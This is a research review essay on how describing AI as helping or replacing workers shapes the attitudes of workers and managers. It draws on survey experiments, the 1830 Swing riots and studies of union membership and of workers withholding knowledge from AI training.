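To measure a framing effect, a researcher could tell 1,000 call-centre agents about the same voice bot, with the same abilities and the same staffing plan. A randomly chosen half would read that the bot frees agents for difficult calls, and the other half would read that it answers calls agents now handle. If 60% of the first half and 50% of the second welcomed the bot, the framing effect would be ten percentage points.

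Friis and Riley asked people to imagine a different machine that was both better and cheaper, so the rise from 30% to 58% is not a framing effect either. The result cannot show whether quality or price mattered more. They also always asked about the advanced AI second, and some people may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that they should.

The same problem affects an older, much-cited result. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that patients were reluctant to accept medical care from AI, but not when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. Those patients had good reason to see the two arrangements differently, since a doctor still made the decision in the second.

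What employers say about AI often differs from what their employees believe. *When Creating an AI Strategy, Don't Overlook Employee Perception* (De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer, 2026) draws on a survey of over 1,200 desk workers in several countries. Many leaders stressed that AI would augment workers, yet a significant share of employees saw it as a threat to their jobs. The survey cannot show whether the leaders' message failed or prevented even more alarm.

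### Money, consultation and an imaginary technology

In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that kept the description of the technology constant and varied the terms on which it was introduced. They surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January 2024, over half of them in the United States. Amazon, which automates much of its warehouse work, sponsored the survey. The researchers, all from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed it and did the research independently.

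Every participant imagined that their employer was about to introduce a technology that would help them do their "core work faster and more reliably". They then read the same four comments from imaginary colleagues. One colleague feared job cuts, another thought the company might grow and hire, a third doubted that management understood the job, and a fourth would welcome a machine that took over "the 20% of my job that I hate".

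The researchers then randomly divided the workers into three groups. The first group's employer already had a plan for introducing the technology. The second group's employer asked for their feedback and promised to use it. The third group's employer offered a bonus to workers who used the technology to become more efficient. All the workers then rated how the technology would affect their own job, including their pay, autonomy, skills and job security, from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

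The first group's average was 3.20. The bonus raised it by 0.05, a tiny effect of about 7% of a standard deviation. The invitation to give feedback lowered it by 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Although the description of the bonus did not mention job security, the paper's estimates imply that it raised the share of workers who expected the technology to make their job more secure from about 27% to just under 30%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that workers may take a bonus as a sign that the company is healthy, or may expect the incentive to improve their own performance.

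Even this small effect may come partly from resentment at a settled decision rather than from money. The first group read that the employer had already made its plan, and the bonus group did not.

The researchers offer two explanations for why consultation failed. One sentence about feedback may have been too weak, or only some workers may care about having a say. A third possibility is that workers did not believe the promise. In any case, little can be inferred from the result about the effect of a union with a contractual right to negotiate over a new system, which gives workers a much stronger say.

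All three groups in the experiment read the same pitch and the same mixed comments, so it didn't test whether "it helps you" works better than "it replaces you". A separate part of the survey comes a little closer to that question. Among US workers, those who expected automation to improve their safety and comfort outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 30 percentage points, but on job security, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 5 points. The same workers could therefore respond quite differently to a manager who talks about safety and comfort than to one who talks about staff numbers.

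People don't always avoid a machine that they believe will displace jobs. After seeing pictures of a humanoid robot called Phoenix, 58% of workers agreed that it would displace jobs, but 44% were interested in training to use it. Workers who felt valued by their employer were also more optimistic about automation, by around 0.1 points on the five-point scale, about twice the effect of the bonus. They may have been more positive about everything, or had better reason to trust how their employer would use the machine.

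### New facts and changes of emphasis

An employer who talks mainly about the tedious work a tool will remove is changing the emphasis. If workers then become less hostile, their views depend on which side of the technology they have in mind. But if the employer shows that other offices have used the tool for three years without cutting staff, workers learn a relevant fact, which they may go on believing after they forget the presentation.

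The distinction between changing the emphasis and giving new facts is less clear in a real workplace. Workers who hear their manager stress that AI will assist them may treat this as evidence about staffing plans, although it is not very reliable evidence.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Is Near, Isn't It?*, tested the effect of giving people facts. In early 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the US and German workforces. More than half expected automation to raise unemployment in general, while fewer than 30% worried about losing their own job. The economists told one randomly chosen group about a study that had found no significant fall in total employment from robots. They told another that robots had reduced the share of jobs held by low-skilled workers, and told a control group neither.

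The first message reduced fear of rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone with median fear to about the 44th percentile. Fears about the economy fell most among pessimists, but worries about people's own jobs eased mainly among those who had been less pessimistic. An employer who used this message to calm its most anxious staff might therefore ease their fears about the economy but not about their own jobs.

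People also drew different political conclusions from the same fact. Those who were already optimistic wanted less government intervention, those who had been neutral wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their views on policy. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang similarly found that telling American workers that automation threatened jobs convinced them but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

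Arntz and colleagues did not ask people about a machine in their own workplace. The fact they used was also open to dispute because, as they acknowledge, one prominent US study had found that robots reduced employment. The evidence that an employer introducing AI in 2026 can offer is even less settled.

Several newer experiments give people facts about AI. *AI Survey France* shows some workers a chart that scores their own occupation from 0 to 100 on how far AI can automate, augment and simplify it. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* gives online workers and freelancers, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, one of six messages and asks whether they intend to adopt AI. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, examines whether information about costs and benefits changes how fair people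 in four English-speaking countries consider a firm's decision to automate.

The registered design of *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* compares the two descriptions most directly. One group watches a video about technologies that substitute for labour, another watches one about technologies that complement it, and a control group learns about an unrelated economic theorem. Comparisons with the control group should show whether the complement video reassures people or the substitute video alarms them. But the videos also teach some economics, so a difference between the groups could come from what people learn as well as from which effect the video emphasises.

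*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a similar comparison. The researchers gave each of 1,150 people, a sample meant to represent Germany's working population, one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. The articles presented the robots as good or bad for job security, safety or workers' autonomy. Participants then rated the risks, benefits and overall value of such robots.

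Whether the article was positive or negative affected all three ratings and how people weighed risks against benefits. After a positive article, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived benefits went with a rise of 0.45 in overall value, however risky people thought the robots were. After a negative article, the rise was 0.63 for someone who saw average risk, but the estimates imply only about 0.31 for someone who saw risk one standard deviation above average. If that pattern holds at work, a list of benefits will have the least effect on people who have just had bad news and are frightened by it.

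The main analysis combines the three topics, so it does not show how much the job-security articles mattered alone. There was no neutral article, so it is unclear whether the difference came from the good news or the bad news. The articles also presented evidence as well as changing the emphasis. For example, the positive article on safety reported a study in which assembly robots had sharply reduced accidents.

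For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that advises campaigners on wording, tested 32 short messages on 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Each person received one message and had to spend at least 30 seconds on it, while a control group read nothing. The messages were mostly about biased data, regulation and human involvement in AI, and none compared helping workers with replacing them.

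One message comes close, because it stressed that people design, test and use every AI system. It reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% in one version and 6% in another, relative to the control group. But a call-centre agent can accept that AI needs engineers and still expect to be replaced. With so many messages and several outcomes for each, some differences would also look significant by chance, and the institute's graphs cover only a handful of the messages.

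### What a single survey can miss

If 94% of people already approve of AI that assists workers, even a perfect message can raise approval by only six points, while a message about replacement could lower it by up to 94. An experiment that used this question could find that bad news changes opinion more than good news simply because approval started so high, which researchers call a ceiling effect. They could avoid it with a question that divides people more evenly, such as whether workers who learn to use AI are less likely to be replaced. In December 2025, 33% of Americans agreed with that, 33% disagreed and the rest were in the middle, according to Verasight's *Americans are split on whether working alongside AI will protect jobs*.

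The effect of a message on people's answers may also fade. Arntz and colleagues ran a follow-up survey and found that people's fears had not risen again, which suggests that the effect of facts can last. A change of emphasis may fade sooner because it gives people nothing new to remember. Brauner and colleagues measured opinions only in the same session as the article, so we can't tell from their study whether any effect lasted.

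Workers rarely hear just one description. The Commonwealth Bank's staff heard the bank's account of its voice bot and their union's, and had their own experience of the queue. If a complement message alone raised support for a tool by ten points and a substitute message alone lowered it by ten, workers who heard both might end up where they started or side with whichever speaker they trusted more. Most of these experiments measure the effect of one message on people who hear no opposing message. The MIT experiment is a partial exception because its imaginary colleagues disagreed, which may be one reason its effects were so small.

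Political parties could soon supply more replies to these descriptions of AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, starting from the observation that AI had not yet become strongly polarising. If parties take clear sides, people may judge a description of AI by who is speaking, and experiments run before then will overstate how easily an employer can change their minds.

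US workers have also become more pessimistic about AI. In 2024, the MIT survey found that their expectations for pay and job security were only slightly negative on balance. By August 2026, two-thirds expected AI to make their jobs worse, according to an Ipsos poll reported in NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but reassuring workers now means overcoming more fear.

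The largest gap is that participants have little to lose. Friis and Riley did not ask people whether they would accept the automation of their own occupation. Riley acknowledges in the SUFE article that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening". The registered study *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* tries to get closer to real behaviour by inferring opposition from people's choices as well as their opinions. That would help, but people still give up much less when they make a choice in a survey than when they strike for a week without pay.

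The people surveyed may not be the ones who decide whether to adopt a tool. Managers can delay one, which is why Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* on 2,000 managers. A worker who gives a lower score on a five-point scale is not necessarily willing to strike. Researchers have not yet completed an experiment in which they tell some workers that a real tool in their workplace will help them, tell others that it will replace them, and then record who uses it and who resists it.

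## How the two descriptions change managers' adoption and checking of AI

When executives order a company to use AI, its managers choose which tasks to use it for, how hard to press reluctant staff and how carefully to check the output. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Executives have the formal authority to introduce AI, but the people who run daily operations often have the real authority, partly because they control what information reaches the executives.

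Merritt and colleagues call managers "gatekeepers". They point to soccer-ball factories in Pakistan, where workers who disliked a cost-saving technology misinformed the owners about it, and adoption stayed low. An executive may find it just as hard to contradict a manager who says an AI trial went badly.

In *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*, an article for the polling firm Gallup, Kemp describes resistance from middle managers and frontline staff as a common bottleneck. Korst, Puntoni and Tambe (2026) write in *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It’s Costing Companies* that middle managers in large US companies are more cautious about AI than executives and report lower returns from it. Middle managers see the tool at work every day, so their caution may reflect better knowledge of how well it performs rather than obstruction.

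### A two-minute video about job losses

Merritt and colleagues tested whether information about AI changes what managers plan to do with it. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people, from shift supervisors to executives, who supervised at least one employee in the United States or Britain. Each manager watched one of three videos, chosen at random.

One group of managers watched a video about productivity. They heard that programmers with AI assistants finish coding tasks 56% faster and that AI tools made customer-support staff 14% more productive. A second group watched a video about displacement. They heard that AI could automate over half the tasks in 46% of occupations and that early-career employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. The displacement video ended with a warning that people on the manager's own team could lose their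 jobs if the manager adopted AI. The control group heard neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they are headquartered.

Managers who saw the displacement video scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than the control group on their intention to adopt AI and 0.46 lower on their willingness to argue for it. About two in three of them were less keen to adopt AI than the average manager in the control group, compared with about half of the control group itself. The effect is roughly six times that of the bonus in the MIT experiment on workers, though the two studies measured different attitudes.

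The productivity video made little difference. It raised managers' willingness to argue for AI by 0.11 standard deviations. That effect is statistically significant on its own, but with two videos and four outcomes, one result of that size could easily arise by chance. The video had no detectable effect on plans to adopt AI or employ people. Before watching it, over 70% of managers already felt positive about AI, and more than half expected it mainly to assist their team, while 13% expected it mainly to replace people. The video did raise support by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used AI.

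News of displacement made managers want less AI as well as fewer staff. If they had been trying to save on wages, they should have wanted more AI. Managers' staffing intentions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which put about 58% of them below the control group's average. The drop was 0.33 among US managers and a statistically insignificant 0.08 among British ones, though adjusting for differences in the managers' attitudes and existing plans narrowed this gap. The video did not change how willing managers were to argue for hiring or against layoffs.

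To find out why managers pulled back, Merritt and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. They measured how much the video changed managers' beliefs about AI, then multiplied that by how strongly those beliefs were associated with their plans. Lower perceived benefits accounted for nearly 40% of the fall in intended adoption, and higher perceived risks for another 30%. For the fall in willingness to argue for AI, the shares were about 40% and 42%. The same beliefs explained little of the fall in staffing intentions, which the researchers think may reflect a general sense of uncertainty.

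News of displacement made AI seem less beneficial to managers, which is odd because a machine that can do more of people's work should be worth more to an employer. Managers may have counted harm to staff against the benefits. Or the video may have worsened their opinion of AI in general, so that they rated it less favorably on every question. In that case, their beliefs about benefits and risks did not cause the change in their plans. The analysis can't rule this out, because managers answered the questions about beliefs after the ones about plans.

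Concern for employees explains little of the displacement video's effect on adoption. The video raised managers' concern about ethics and employee welfare by 0.16 standard deviations, but accounting for that concern reduced the estimated effect on adoption by only about 2%. The two survey questions used to measure it may be too crude to capture a manager's loyalty to a team. Managers who had been planning to hire reacted more strongly against adopting AI, perhaps because they feared executives would offer them software instead of people.

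Like Brauner and colleagues' newspaper articles, the videos differed in facts as well as emphasis. Each group heard different research and forecasts, and the displacement group also got a direct warning about its own staff. The productivity video didn't present AI purely as a complement either, since higher productivity can also lead to job losses. The experiment shows that bad news about jobs can discourage managers from adopting AI. Calling a familiar tool a replacement without giving new evidence might have a much smaller effect.

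### AI in place of a junior hire

From June to August 2026, Rost and Stephany (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to choose between AI and a person. Most of these managers were probably more senior than those in the US and British study. The researchers posted the questionnaire to chief executives, and in an earlier round 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members. The firms were manufacturers or information businesses, such as software companies and tax consultancies.

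Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. Half, chosen at random, read that the work involved standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest read that it involved tasks requiring judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations. All the managers then rated how likely the firm would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

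The average was about 3.2 for standardised work, slightly above the midpoint, and 0.54 points lower for complex work, slightly below the midpoint. Both halves considered AI as a replacement for a hire, so the experiment does not compare the two frames. But it suggests that a company-wide statement that AI will help or replace staff is not specific enough to predict what managers will do, because the same managers would probably treat standardised and complex junior work differently.

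Managers who used AI at least several times a week were 0.39 points more willing to use it instead of hiring, after controlling for their firm's use of AI and other differences. They may have learned from experience what AI can do, or they may have used it often because they already favoured it.

Before they read the scenario, the managers also predicted how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect. For entry-level staff, 31% expected to hire fewer people and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want a larger number of experienced people to direct and check the AI, but they rejected that hypothesis. Managers expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers too, though by less than hiring of entry-level workers.

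This is weaker evidence against complementarity than it may seem. As in the elasticity example, AI that makes each experienced employee more productive can still reduce hiring if sales barely grow. Managers also reported only the direction of the expected change in hiring, so a few firms that hire many more people could outweigh a larger number that hire slightly fewer. Some managers may also have blamed AI for cuts that had other causes. Among firms whose revenue was falling and seemed likely to keep falling, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with no sustained rise or fall in revenue.

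The German managers seem more comfortable with replacing people than those who watched the displacement video. This may be because a chief executive benefits from the saved wages, while a team manager loses a colleague and perhaps some standing in the company. Neither study tests this, and the two used different questions in different countries.

The German managers still thought it important for a human to critically review the AI's output, rating this 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and 0.15 points higher for complex work. But rating review as important on a questionnaire takes less effort than reviewing a document line by line, and managers may review a document less carefully if they think someone else is responsible for it.

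### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. According to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the same research, leaders assume this will make the technology feel less foreign to workers or show investors that the company is ambitious.

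The phrase "AI employee" does not clearly describe AI as either a complement or a substitute. It may suggest a helpful colleague, but an employee also fills a post that a person could have held. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that companies should put AI on the org chart if they want people to "feel like they can be easily replaced by AI".

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the managers to an experiment, and 813 took part and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third group read that the drafts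 came from Alex, a human employee. Within each profession, the documents were identical across the three groups.

Wiles and colleagues scored accuracy with a measure called F1, which combines the share of errors a manager caught (recall, R) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A manager who catches four of ten errors and also flags two correct passages has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.5.

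After the review, managers could ask for another reviewer, with a small reward at stake. They gained tickets if they asked after catching fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they asked after catching more than half. They also divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI and the company's leaders.

Across all 813 managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the average under the "AI tool" label, and the second is that average plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

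| Outcome | Company does not list AI agents | Company lists AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 45% → 42% | 50% → 72% |
| Responsibility given to oneself | 62% → 62% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 12% → 14% | 19% → 27% |

In companies that list AI agents, accuracy fell by about 16% and requests for another reviewer rose by 44%. The share of errors that managers caught fell from about 37% to 30%. Wiles gave a likely explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet "Steve", they might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake.

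Most of these managers had missed more than half the errors, so asking for help was often the right choice under the experiment's rules. The extra requests for review were therefore not necessarily a failure of oversight. The "AI employee" label brought the managers' requests more into line with how well they had done. A company with a careful second reviewer might lose little except time, but there is a risk that the second reviewer also assumes somebody else is responsible.

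If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies that list AI agents, the subgroup had only about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers also could not randomly assign companies to list AI agents. Companies that do are larger and more enthusiastic about AI, though Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or how often they used AI. They argue that the label matters only where it is credible. This is plausible, but it needs testing on a larger group of managers at these companies.

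The two descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with a tool they had recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts and had been on their team for six months. People may check a new tool more carefully than a system they have relied on for six months, and they may feel more responsible for drafts they wrote themselves, whatever they call the software.

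Some accounts of the experiment leave out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises it as a study of more than 1,200 managers who found 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an "employee", which reads as though the effect applied to all the managers. HCAMag reports that the label barely mattered to most managers, but also that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny. In the full sample, however, managers were about equally accurate whether they thought a human employee or an AI tool had produced the drafts.

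The "AI employee" label had no significant effect on managers' desire to adopt AI tools for their work or on their fears about job security. Nearly 90% of those in the tool group already wanted to adopt such tools. Kropp and colleagues also warn that treating AI as an employee erodes trust. The paper's evidence for this is correlational. Managers whose leaders spoke of AI as a teammate or employee were more optimistic about AI, but trusted their company's use of it less and worried more about their jobs.

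HCAMag reports that Wiles advises making one person answerable for each agent's work. The experiment did not test whether that would restore careful checking.

### Whether managers do what they say

Merritt and colleagues asked managers about their plans just after they watched a video. They acknowledge that nobody has yet linked such answers to real decisions about AI or staff. Executives can also overrule a reluctant manager, and about a quarter of the managers in the study said their company already required staff to use AI. In such a company, a manager who dislikes the tool probably can't refuse it, but can give it only trivial tasks or do nothing when staff ignore it.

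Rost and Stephany's respondents had more power to carry out their plans, but the scenario left out much that would affect a real decision, including wages, the cost of installing the AI and the quality of the applicants.

Managers' answers can change a great deal when they have something to lose. Wiles and colleagues first asked managers whether they wanted another reviewer, with no penalty for saying yes, and 98% of the comparison group said yes. When managers would lose tickets for an unnecessary request, only 45% did. Managers who say they would hold back AI might similarly reconsider if doing so meant missing a target or arguing with their boss.

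Attitudes to AI sometimes predict behaviour, as de Mello and colleagues found for moral opposition. But that opposition was presumably a settled conviction, whereas the managers had just watched a two-minute video.

The experiment could also understate the effect of bad news about jobs. Managers who hear their own executives talk about cutting staff month after month have much stronger reason to worry than people who watch one video from strangers. Merritt and colleagues note that job losses have become the dominant theme in reporting on AI, so some managers in the control group had probably heard similar warnings already. That would make the video's measured effect smaller than the effect of hearing such warnings for the first time.

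## Whether fear of replacement leads to organised action

To show that fear of replacement leads workers to act, a researcher would ideally measure exposure (whether the technology reached someone's workplace), belief (whether that person expected to lose work to it) and action (whether they then joined a union, went on strike or otherwise resisted). Most research covers only two of these. Studies of exposure and action can show that machines lead to unrest, but not that fear was the reason. When researchers measure belief and action without exposure, they can show that frightened people organise, but the fear may have had nothing to do with machines.

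### Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830–32

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent, in south-east England, began rioting. Over the next two years the "Captain Swing" riots spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

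The threshing machine was almost a pure substitute for workers. Labourers had threshed by hand in winter, separating grain from its husks, and the work brought in up to half of their income for the season. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Farmers ran the machines with horses, women and boys, so there was no new skilled work for the men who had threshed by hand.

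Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared records of threshing machines with a count of riots in 9,674 parishes. To find the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes with at least one.

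That comparison could understate the effect if farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble, or overstate it if something else about a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a parish got machines but should have no other effect on rioting. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers found hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes that lay entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish were similar in population density, poor relief, the share of people who worked in farming and the amount of unrest before 1830.

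If soil affected rioting only through the machines, the machines caused some of the riots. That assumption is open to question because wheat-growing parishes may have differed in ways that the records miss, such as farm size. Unrest was also so rare before 1830 that an earlier difference between the parishes would be hard to detect.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A comparison that adjusts for other differences between parishes links each recorded machine to about 0.4 extra riots, but the estimate based on soil is more than six. One reason for the gap is that most machines did not appear in the newspapers. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had advertisements that mentioned one. If about one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, a rough correction would lower the higher estimate to around 0.7 riots per actual machine,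 which is more plausible.

Machines led to less rioting where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half, probably because labourers could leave for the towns. The association was also stronger in districts where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers often kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes. But the results fit the earlier bargaining example, in which a displaced worker's loss depends on what they can earn elsewhere.

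Savings and age may play a similar role today, since Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* lists both among the factors that determine how much losing a job harms a worker. The effect of savings on resistance is harder to predict than the effect of a nearby town, because savings can support a worker through either a long job search or a long strike.

Nobody recorded what the labourers of 1830 believed. A man who had lost his winter work to a machine presumably knew the cause, but he had other grievances. The harvest had been bad and poor relief was under strain. News had also arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. In comments published by the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match.

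The riots may have slowed the technology down. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. That result deserves less weight than the rest because the published article does not include it.

### Job insecurity and joining a union

Joining a union is a much milder response to fear of replacement than burning a barn. Chadi and Goerke (2023), in *Seeking shelter in times of crisis?*, used a survey that follows the same German workers from year to year to test whether people became more likely to belong to a union after becoming more worried about their jobs. Germany suits this question because workers there decide individually whether to join. Members pay about 1% of their wages, and employers often give non-members the same negotiated pay, so members mostly gain protection, including legal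 help in a dispute with their employer.

Workers rated their concern about job security as none, some or great. Each step up in concern was associated with a chance of union membership about 0.9 percentage points higher, compared with an average membership of about 23%. But unions may also make their members more worried, so Chadi and Goerke looked at events that individual workers could not have caused. Employees who remained after a firm cut its workforce were about 2.5 points more likely to be union members. Each one-point rise in regional unemployment raised membership by about half a point.

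When Chadi and Goerke used these events as instrumental variables, they estimated that one step of extra worry raised the chance of membership by 20 to 44 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.9. A three-step scale measures worry crudely, which could explain part of the gap. Job cuts probably also attract members in other ways, such as by making unions more visible. Chadi and Goerke found that newspapers wrote more about unions when they also reported more on downsizing.

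The evidence that insecurity brings people into unions is fairly convincing, but it concerns the fear of losing a job for any reason, not specifically to a machine. Joining a union also doesn't make someone willing to strike, since a worker may join just to have a lawyer if something goes wrong.

Pezold, Jäger and Nüß (2023), in *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity*, examined a different part of job insecurity, how hard it would be to find another job. In theory, this could make organising more or less likely. People who could easily find new work have less to fear from an employer who punishes union supporters, but they can also leave instead of organising.

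Pezold and colleagues surveyed over 5,000 US private-sector workers in 2023 and asked each to estimate their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group the actual figure for people of similar age, education, occupation, industry and region. They calculated that raising a worker's estimate by ten percentage points, roughly the difference between a deep recession and a boom, raised the stated chance of voting for a union by 1 point, from about 52%. The stated chance of joining a strike rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

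Even these small effects disappeared when the researchers asked for more than a statement of intent. Workers could give up part of a possible $500 lottery prize to get a brochure on how to unionise their workplace, and they could write a message about unions to their colleagues. The new information about the job market did not make them more willing to do either.

Pezold and colleagues also studied whether changes in local job markets led to organised action across US regions over several decades. They examined three sources of change: national trends in the industries each area depended on, competition from Chinese imports, and the number of people reaching retirement or starting work. None had a consistent effect on union membership, union elections or strikes. The results for Chinese imports are the most relevant to AI, because cheap imports, like machines, can eliminate jobs that workers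 were doing well.

The German and American results may differ because union protection is harder to get in the US. A German worker can join a union alone. In most US workplaces, at least 30% of the staff must sign a petition, and a majority must then vote for the union. Employers faced charges of illegal conduct in 41.5% of the union elections held in 2016 and 2017. Even a union that wins may not get a contract, since a narrow victory raises the chance of ever getting one by only about 27 percentage points. An American who fears for their job may want a union as much as a German does but be unable to get one without the support of most coworkers.

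In the US experiment, better job prospects had more than twice as much effect on support for union activity among workers who expected strong opposition from management. This suggests that fear of losing their jobs can keep workers from organising, as well as lead them to organise for protection.

### Support for rules, and who has a union

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, commissioned a poll on AI from the firm David Binder Research and released it ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, which also draws on focus groups and other surveys, reports that more than 90% of working people favoured protections for jobs and privacy, and 94% thought workers should know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7% of those with a job said their employer had told them how or when it used AI to monitor them. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and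 Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 79% of voters opposed using AI without meaningful human oversight and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it.

The federation was promoting its own programme for AI at work, and the poll tested support for that programme. The results measure opinion about rules, and people can support a rule without being willing to lose a day's pay for it. When more than nine in ten people agree with something, their answers also can't help identify the minority who would act on it.

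Many of the workers with most reason to worry have no union. Brookings' *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, published in October 2024, calls this a "great mismatch". It measured exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help complete in half the time or less. Office and administrative work stood out, with nearly 19 million workers, most of them women, in jobs such as bookkeeper, payroll clerk and legal secretary. AI also seemed likely to complete many of the tasks in this work without human oversight.

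In 2023 about 10% of US workers belonged to a union, but unions represented only 1% of workers in finance, one of the most exposed industries. Education was the exception, with medium exposure and much higher union representation. The Commonwealth Bank's call-centre staff could take their dispute to a tribunal through their union, but very few American bank workers have a union to do the same.

Exposure in this sense covers both help and replacement, so it does not show who will lose work. But the mismatch makes it risky to judge workers' fear from the number of disputes in their industry. Suppose a unionised workplace has a 5% chance of a dispute over technology in a given year, fear of replacement doubles that to 10%, and workplaces without a union never have disputes. If everyone in finance is afraid but only 1% of workplaces have a union, 0.1% of workplaces will have a dispute. In an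 industry where nobody is afraid but 20% of workplaces have a union, 1% will, ten times the rate in finance.

### Holding back knowledge

Workers who cannot organise can still make an AI system worse. Many workplace systems are trained on records of people doing their jobs, such as call recordings, chat logs and screen captures, and workers have some control over what those records contain.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested whether workers would share less if they knew that AI systems learn from data collected while people work. They showed 1,039 full-time US workers one of two videos, each about two minutes long. Both videos described AI that could handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides, and both warned that AI might be able to copy some of what the viewer did at work. Only one explained how such systems learn. The experiment therefore tested how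 workers respond to learning that their own cooperation may help to replace them, rather than comparing workers who feared replacement with workers who did not.

Workers who saw the explanation were less willing to record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail or accept more monitoring. An index of their unwillingness to share knowledge was 35% higher than in the other group. They were also somewhat more likely to expect to slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance. About 60% of participants had useful work information that they could withhold, in personal messages or personal AI accounts.

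Those answers measure beliefs and intentions. To measure action, Cullen and colleagues asked participants, who earned extra money by answering surveys, whether their responses could be used to develop an AI that answers surveys in people's place. In the 2025 draft, the explanation reduced agreement by only about 3%. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports a much larger effect from a later version. Among 971 participants, 41% of those who had seen the explanation turned down a $10 bonus for their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others.

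Refusing $10 is better evidence than an answer on a scale because the person gives up money. But survey-takers are doing a side job and have no manager to displease. An employee whose boss asks for written instructions on how to do their job would find it harder to refuse, though they would also have much more to lose by agreeing.

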